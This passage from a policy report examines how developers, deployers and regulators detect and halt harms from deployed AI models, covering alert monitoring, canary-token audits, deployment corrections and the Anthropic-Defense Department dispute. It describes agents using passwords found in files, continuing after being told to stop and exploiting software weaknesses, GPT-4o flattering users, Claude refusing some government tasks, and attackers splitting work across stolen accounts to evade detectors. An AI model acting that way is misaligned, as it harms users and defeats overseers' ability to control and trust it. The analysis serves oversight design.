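Under the 30-day rule, Anthropic would have employed those people. With EFS, the customer has to employ them. As Help Net Security puts it, "the alert queue is now yours to staff." If the traffic comes from 100 customers of equal size, each receives about 100 alerts a month and spends 17 hours on them. The ten dangerous requests come from at most ten customers, so at least 90 customers spend those hours without finding one. After a few months of this, a manager might reasonably tell the staff to skim the alerts.

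When each customer investigates its own alerts, no single team gains experience with all of them. A central team that reads 10,000 alerts soon learns which kinds are usually false and can tell the engineers to adjust the detector. If a hundred customers split those alerts evenly, each sees only 1% of them, and the developer learns nothing from their investigations unless they report the results. A one-word reply for each alert, "real" or "false", would let the developer improve the detector without seeing any text.

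Comparing requests should greatly reduce the workload. Suppose the 10 million requests come from 20,000 accounts that send 500 each, and one stolen account sent all ten dangerous ones. False flags average one for every two accounts. If the system alerts staff only when an account reaches five flags, about three innocent accounts will trigger an alert by chance, and the stolen account almost certainly will too. The staff would then have about four accounts to investigate instead of 10,000 requests.

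That result depends on false flags occurring at random, which they would not do in practice. A bank employs security testers to look for weaknesses in its software, and their questions would resemble an attacker's every week. The bank can recognise its testers immediately, while the developer would have to guess, so the customer is better placed to investigate this kind of false alert.

### Who can interpret an alert

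The customer can also compare an alert with its other records. It can feed Safety Cases into the system that collects security warnings from across the company, then check whether the employee whose key was used entered the building that day, or whether an unusual download happened in the same minute. A developer with 30 days of conversations would not have these other records.

Interpreting what the model did is harder for the customer. Suppose the claims assistant itself triggers an alert by using a password it found in an unrelated file, much as the agent at PocketOS did. The bank's analyst can read the entire conversation but may not know whether the model does this habitually, was following hidden instructions in a customer's letter, or made a one-off mistake. Each cause calls for a different response. If it is a habit, the bank should take away every password the assistant could find,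 and if a letter caused it, the bank should look for similar letters.

The developer may have seen the same behaviour in its tests and know what triggers it. With OpenAI's system, the developer would learn the alert's category and severity but could not see whether the trigger was present. The bank could send the conversation, but the analyst has little reason to do so if the alert looks like an internal security matter. OpenAI invites customers to share text for appeals, to clarify legitimate activity and to support investigations into verified abuse. A confusing model failure that involves no misuse does not obviously fit any of these.

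An easier step would be for the developer to tell the bank more. The developer could attach a note to each category of alert, listing which versions of the model were known to behave this way, under what conditions, and what other customers had done about it. The note would contain nothing from the bank's files, so it would raise no privacy objection. It could still help attackers, so the developer might have to limit who received it.

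In the claims example, even the alert may not reach the bank. The integrator holds the account with the developer, so it is the customer in both systems and would ordinarily store the text and receive the alerts, but it may not know that the employee was on holiday. Anthropic says it is working to support products that other companies build for eligible customers, which might eventually let the bank keep its own records.

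Both systems also depend on the customer being honest. A company that used a model to plan fraud would receive the alerts about its own fraud and could delete them. OpenAI's signal offers some protection, because OpenAI learns that something serious has happened and can act without the company's help. EFS seems to rely more on customer selection, since only eligible organisations may join. A large bank has a regulator and a reputation to protect, but one of its departments might still prefer not to escalate an embarrassing alert.

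### Attacks that involve several customers

An attacker who has stolen keys from several companies can split an attack between them. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps, the attacker uses keys from five companies for four steps each, and the detector needs eight related steps to recognise the attack. A detector that searches each company's storage separately would miss it, though a developer that stored all the companies' text together could find it.

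Attackers could plausibly work this way. Pogorelec describes an operation from Anthropic's September threat report in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. The operation targeted about 50 organisations, but the report of the case does not establish that the attacker used their accounts to reach the model. Still, software that can divide tasks among agents could also divide them among stolen accounts.

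Anthropic presents EFS as monitoring across "time and accounts", and OpenAI wants to catch people who coordinate across accounts. Neither announcement specifies whether the detector may compare different customers' conversations. If it does, banks that asked for separate storage and keys would probably want an explanation.

OpenAI could compare the signals instead. If five customers produced alerts in the same unusual category on the same day, that would be worth investigating, even without the text. Comparing alerts would not catch the 20-step attack, because no company's four steps would trigger one. To catch that attack, the detector would also have to send weaker signals, such as a count of mildly suspicious requests, and OpenAI would then learn more about what each customer's employees do.

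Cloud platforms divide the evidence further. On Amazon Bedrock and on the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company both handles the data and runs the safeguards. If an attacker used one key at Amazon and another at Google, the two competitors might have to compare alerts to detect the attack.

### Misbehaviour by the model itself

Both companies designed their systems mainly to catch people who misuse a model, but both also mention agents that misbehave on their own. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that keeps acting after someone tells it to stop. According to Pogorelec, EFS can flag an agent that exploits a software weakness to get into an internal database or an outside system. This fits what Claude did in the cybersecurity tests of 2026, although those tests ran with reduced safeguards and on different terms.

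A detector that reads only prompts and responses depends on what the agent and its tools wrote down, so it could miss an incident for the same reason Anthropic's monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident. The customer can check the text against what happened on its network, which is a good reason to send the alert to the customer.

Neither system seems likely to find the bank's refund problem, because a £400 refund in a long file does not look like an attack, a stolen key or an agent out of control. But if the developer learned from its tests that long files cause errors, it could use the same systems, with the bank's permission, to run a new search that counted refund decisions in files above a certain length. Only the count would leave the bank. Neither company has announced such a service.

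### Whether companies keep their retention promises

Customers have often had to take ZDR on trust because they cannot see what happens on someone else's servers. Canary tokens offer a way to check. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) summarises a study in which the security company Dragos put these tokens in two million prompts and found three breaches of AI providers, theft of prompts, and ZDR settings that providers had ignored.

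A canary token is bait that alerts its owner when someone uses it. Each prompt contained a unique web link and realistic but worthless keys to an empty Amazon cloud account. If a person or program opened the link or tried the keys, the researchers knew which prompt it had read and which route that prompt had taken. *Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) reports about 2,000 routes. McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells software that removes passwords from prompts, so the company benefits from alarm about the results.

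None of the three breached providers knew of the intrusion until the researchers told them. The thieves tested some of the stolen keys within hours. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026) reports that in one breach they took every request the researchers had sent to the provider during several short periods, and that in the other two the stolen requests included some with a zero data retention (ZDR) setting. A promise to delete text after processing offers little protection against an intruder who copies it on arrival.

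Many of the routes involved middlemen. Some customers buy access through a router, a service that forwards each request to one of many companies that run models. The request may also pass through other routers or a marketplace that picks the cheapest seller, and every company along the way can read it in full. McDaniel notes that a privacy setting binds only the first of these companies. One router forwarded requests to a marketplace it had not disclosed, and several hundred routes passed through a system that nobody could identify.

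OpenRouter, a large service of this kind, responded on 22 November by removing three providers and withdrawing ZDR status from 125 endpoints, each one provider's access point for one model. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) adds that the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself, and that an endpoint must pass a check before it regains its status.

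One result was that a Chinese AI laboratory, which Dragos did not name, had extracted links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, and from about two-thirds of those with a setting against data collection or retention. Two days after OpenRouter's announcement, the Chinese developer MiniMax acknowledged that its own security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, saved them in a security log and automatically visited some of them. Some of these requests had a ZDR setting, so the monitoring had kept data that customers had asked not to be retained. MiniMax said it had switched off this processing on the affected routes, deleted the links and found no other exposure of prompts or responses.

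The study did not measure how well Private Safety Processing or EFS works, and its worst results come from routes with resellers or from providers that intruders had already broken into. A bank that buys directly from the developer avoids the resellers. But customer-controlled storage eliminates only the copies the developer would otherwise have kept. If the integrator sends the claims assistant's requests through a router to save money, the bank's letters may still end up in the logs of a company the bank doesn't know about.

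The bank can plant its own canaries, and OpenRouter is adapting the researchers' method to test its providers continuously. Such tests can prove that somebody broke a promise, but passing them doesn't prove compliance, because a provider that stores every prompt will pass if it never opens a link or tries a key.

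## Giving the power to intervene to a different party

Documents, incident reports and safety alerts bring knowledge to a party that can act on it. The alternative is to give the power to act to a different party. A developer can reserve the right to suspend its customers' use of a model, a deployer can take over a copy of the model and run it, or a regulator can order either of them to stop. Each arrangement makes some action possible or quicker, but the party that gains the power usually still lacks some of the knowledge it needs to use that power well.

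### Restrictions imposed by the developer

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, proposed that developers prepare for the possibility that their tests miss a danger and the model is already in use. They borrowed from the way cybersecurity teams respond to incidents, and divided the work into preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. A follow-up, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), lists the available corrections, which range from limits on particular users to shutting down the model. In the claims example, they would work as follows:

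| Correction | What the developer would do | Who else it would affect | What the developer must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict a user | Suspend the integrator's account | The integrator's other banks | Which account has the problem |
| Limit frequency | Cap the number of requests | The same banks | Which account has the problem |
| Restrict a feature | Block tool requests in very long files | Every customer that uses tools with such files | That length causes the errors |
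| Restrict a use | Forbid refund decisions in its terms | Customers whose refund decisions are sound | That money depends on the model |
| Shut down the model | Withdraw it everywhere | All 5,000 customers | Only that something is seriously wrong |

A developer that runs its own API can apply most of these corrections within minutes, because every request passes through its computers. If a cloud company runs the model, the developer may have to ask that company to act. None of the corrections work on open weights that somebody has already downloaded, so O'Brien and colleagues limited their proposal to models whose developers control access. They also recommended that developers include the corrections in their contracts, so that customers know in advance what might happen.

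The broadest correction requires the least knowledge but does the most unintended harm. Suppose the developer learns of the 4% error rate but can't tell which customers have long files, so it withdraws the model from everyone. The bank avoids its net loss of £1,500 a day, but a customer of the same size with short files loses the £500 a day that the assistant saved it. The withdrawal does more good than harm only if more than a quarter of the customers have the bank's problem.

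That calculation leaves out the harm from doing it suddenly. The bank may have moved its experienced handlers to other work, and customers with genuine fraud claims would have to wait while it brought those handlers back. A developer can reduce the damage by keeping an older version ready, or by giving notice when the danger allows it. O'Brien and colleagues also list harm to the developer among the disincentives, and this gives the developer a reason to wait too long.

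### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI could use any of these corrections without consulting another company, because it had trained GPT-4o and operated ChatGPT, the product in which most people used the model. On 24 April it began releasing an update that made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Users posted examples online, including one of the model praising someone for stopping their medication.

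OpenAI described its response the following month in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. It completed the release on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday staff could see that the model was not behaving as they intended. Late that night they changed ChatGPT's standing instructions, which reduced the problem without changing the model. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, compared with 30 for the separate companies in the bank example.

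OpenAI had both the knowledge and the power to intervene, which made the repair quick but didn't prevent the mistake. Before the release, some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the usual tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the update. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have blocked the release, so it went ahead, a decision it later called wrong. It also had plenty of data from the deployment, but some of it was misleading. The company had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

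Few people are likely to have depended on an update that was only days old, and the earlier version was ready to replace it. Withdrawing an established model is harder. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users objected, some because their work relied on the older model and others because they had become attached to it. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

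### Claude at the US Defense Department

A deployer can protect itself from sudden withdrawal by running its own copy of a model. The deployer can halt that copy immediately, keep one version for as long as it likes and refuse updates. If it has the weights and enough expertise, it can also retrain the model. But the deployer still lacks the developer's knowledge of the model, and the developer can no longer spot faults by monitoring the deployer's traffic or fix them remotely.

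The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had much of this control over Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the arrangement, based largely on evidence from Anthropic that the department did not rebut:

| Power | Anthropic | Department and its contractors |
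|---|---|---|
| See the prompts | No | Yes |
| Limit how people use the model | Only through contract terms | Yes |
| Change or shut down the running model | No | Can stop using it or replace it |
| Shape the next version | Yes, through training | Can test it and refuse it |

Claude Gov also gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the scoring software could not block anything. So Anthropic had no direct way to check whether the department was following the contract.

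In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Anthropic had based its proposals on its understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and was not second-guessing the department's expertise in military operations. Anthropic was claiming some authority because of what it knew about the model. That claim is stronger for autonomous weapons, where the question is how reliable Claude is, than for surveillance. Anthropic objected to surveillance partly because existing law did not account for what AI makes possible, and a developer has no special authority on what the law should allow.

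The department held that lawful military decisions belong to the government. On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable but that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to agree, or he would either exclude it as a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. In a public statement, Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but argued that today's AI cannot perform some tasks safely and reliably.

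On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the exclusion. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, gave the department's reasons in a memo on 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations. He also complained that the company wanted an approval role in operational decisions. He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. An Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in a particular operation, although Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to it.

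The department soon narrowed its argument. In a court declaration on 17 March, Michael still warned that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from updates, and the department's lawyers later argued that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version.

Two courts reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for criticizing it publicly, and that the law Hegseth had used was aimed at covert sabotage, not open disagreement over a contract. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel exclusion under a law with a broader definition of risk. The majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) relies partly on the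 restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude, which had stopped it more than once from doing tasks for government users. In one case described in the California order, a health agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem.

Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that "overly constrained" models could shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic argued that it had no remote "kill switch", and the majority replied that the department needs new versions of the models, whose behaviour Anthropic shapes through training. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law did not cover a contractor's honest and open enforcement of its restrictions.

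The two rulings are compatible on the question of control. Anthropic could not switch off the Claude model that the department was already running, but it could decide what the next one would refuse to do. A deployer with its own copy of a model can keep using it without the developer, but needs the developer to get a better one.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) writes that the court will probably agree.

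The dispute also led to a sudden withdrawal, this time ordered by the government. Several agencies cut off Claude within days. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it was disabling Claude and told staff to work out what depended on it and look for alternatives. The Defense Department, which had called the risk unacceptable, gave itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

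### Orders from regulators and auditors

A regulator can halt a system when neither the developer nor the deployer wants to. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority cited a recent leak of some users' chat titles and payment details, and objected that OpenAI did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day and restored it on 28 April, after making changes. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used an OpenAI model, remained available throughout.

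The authority acted quickly because it had learned of the leak from public reports and did not need to understand the model. The order's effect on people's work is less certain. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky first estimated that Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while more people used tools to get around the block. In a later analysis of a larger sample, they found that experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks, while less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code.

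The EU's AI Act provides for slower and more careful orders. Under Article 79, a national authority that finds a risky system breaking the rules can give the company up to 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. Under Article 93, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, and can fine a developer that refuses. If Article 79 covered the bank's assistant, the assistant could make about 840 more wrong refunds in 15 working days, in addition to those it made during the authority's investigation.

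A regulator also begins with less knowledge than either company. It can demand documents and test a model, but it has to know what to look for. Its power is most useful against a company that knows of a danger but won't act on it.

An outside auditor normally can't order a halt unless a law or contract makes its approval a condition of use. But it could examine the developer's test results and the bank's files in confidence, and discover that the bank's work matches the conditions in which the model fails. Somebody would have to pay for the audit, and the auditor would have to repeat it whenever the model or the bank's use changed.

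### Liability for the party that could have prevented the harm

Liability gives the party that can already halt a system a financial reason to do so, without transferring that power to anyone else. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff (1972) later reframed the test as finding the party best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and to act on that comparison, which requires both knowledge and power.

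In the claims example, who should bear the cost of the fault depends on its cause. Suppose each of the developer's 5,000 customers could find the fault with 16 hours of staff testing at £40 an hour, which would cost them £3.2 million in total. A developer that already knew about long files could ask all of them about file length for about £3,300, so it should bear the cost if it stays silent. But if the bank had typed in the wrong refund limit, it could check one setting, while the developer would have to inspect thousands.

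*Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, from the software trade association BSA, draws a similar conclusion about legal duties. It argues that each company's responsibilities should match its role, since each has different information. BSA compares this to privacy law, which distinguishes companies that decide how to use personal data from those that process it for them.

Under duties of this kind, a bank would not have to vouch for training data it never saw, and a developer would not have to monitor every bank. But they could leave nobody responsible for the refund problem, because the developer could show that it had tested its model and the bank could show that it had followed the instructions. To prevent this, the law would also have to require developers to disclose the conditions under which they know their models fail, and deployers to check whether those conditions apply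 to them. BSA is right that the companies have different information, but its members have an interest in narrower duties.

Nannini and colleagues list the EU's revised Product Liability Directive among the laws that companies building AI agents must follow alongside the AI Act. The directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. It makes the manufacturer liable for harm from a defect even if the manufacturer was not negligent. The maker of a defective component can be liable too. If an integrator's product injured somebody because of a defect in the underlying model, that person could sue both the integrator and the developer, and recover the full amount from either.

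The directive includes rules on evidence because companies hold most of the proof. An injured person must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Once the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the injured person has shown that the defect or link is likely. The company can then try to disprove the defect or link.

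These rules could make companies more willing to keep records that show they acted responsibly. But a company only has to disclose evidence it has, and one that deleted the prompts under a zero data retention agreement may have little to hand over. Courts have not yet decided how to treat such cases.

Liability under the directive also depends on who controls the product. A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by showing that a defect arose after the product went on sale. It loses this defence if it still controlled the product and the defect came from its own update or its failure to supply a necessary safety update. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes liable as a manufacturer. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

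The directive would not help most of the victims in this report's examples, even in the EU. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property or loss of data. The directive excludes property that people use only for work and data they use professionally. It would not cover the shopkeeper's lost payment or PocketOS's booking records. Someone whose eating disorder worsened after advice like Tessa's would have a better chance. Other claims depend on contracts and national law, since the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

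### Surveillance, concentrated power and misplaced blame

A developer with the power to suspend harmful uses has to find them first, and it may monitor its customers to do so. To enforce its restriction on mass surveillance, Anthropic would have needed someone to inspect the work of intelligence analysts. Privacy is less of a concern when a correction depends on a simple technical condition. For example, software can block refund requests in files above a certain length without any employee reading a customer's letter.

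Moving authority to developers also gives a few companies power over thousands of others. Thayer (2026), who works at the America First Policy Institute and supported the government in the appeal, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the military faces operational uncertainty when a crucial AI supplier reserves control over lawful uses. A hospital that relied on one model could make the same argument.

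Governments can also misuse this power. Federal agencies dropped Anthropic within days of a presidential order that Lin later found to be unlawful retaliation. Rules agreed in advance would reduce both dangers. They could specify what evidence justifies a halt, require the narrowest measure that would work, and give the affected company a quick appeal. In an emergency, the appeal could come after the halt.

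A company can also give an employee authority on paper but very little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and a human operator may similarly absorb the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and its makers. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control room light showed only that the system had sent a valve the command to close. Operators took it to mean that the valve had closed, but it was stuck open, and they received much of the blame.

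The same concern applies to a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had been looking away from the road, so the blame had some basis. But Uber disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, and relied on the driver to step in.

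The number of options an interface offers is a poor guide to how much control its user has. In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, people who could choose between two actions felt about as responsible as those who could choose among six. The researchers warn that designers might be tempted to add a choice that makes no real difference. For example, a claims handler with "approve" and "reject" buttons could feel fully responsible for a decision without any practical way to check it.

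Suppose the bank responds to the wrong refunds by having ten handlers sign off all 1,000 decisions a day. In an eight-hour day, each handler would have less than five minutes per case, and some of the files run to hundreds of pages. The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't specify how much time they need. Without enough time to read the files, the handlers would miss most of the errors and be recorded as having approved those decisions.
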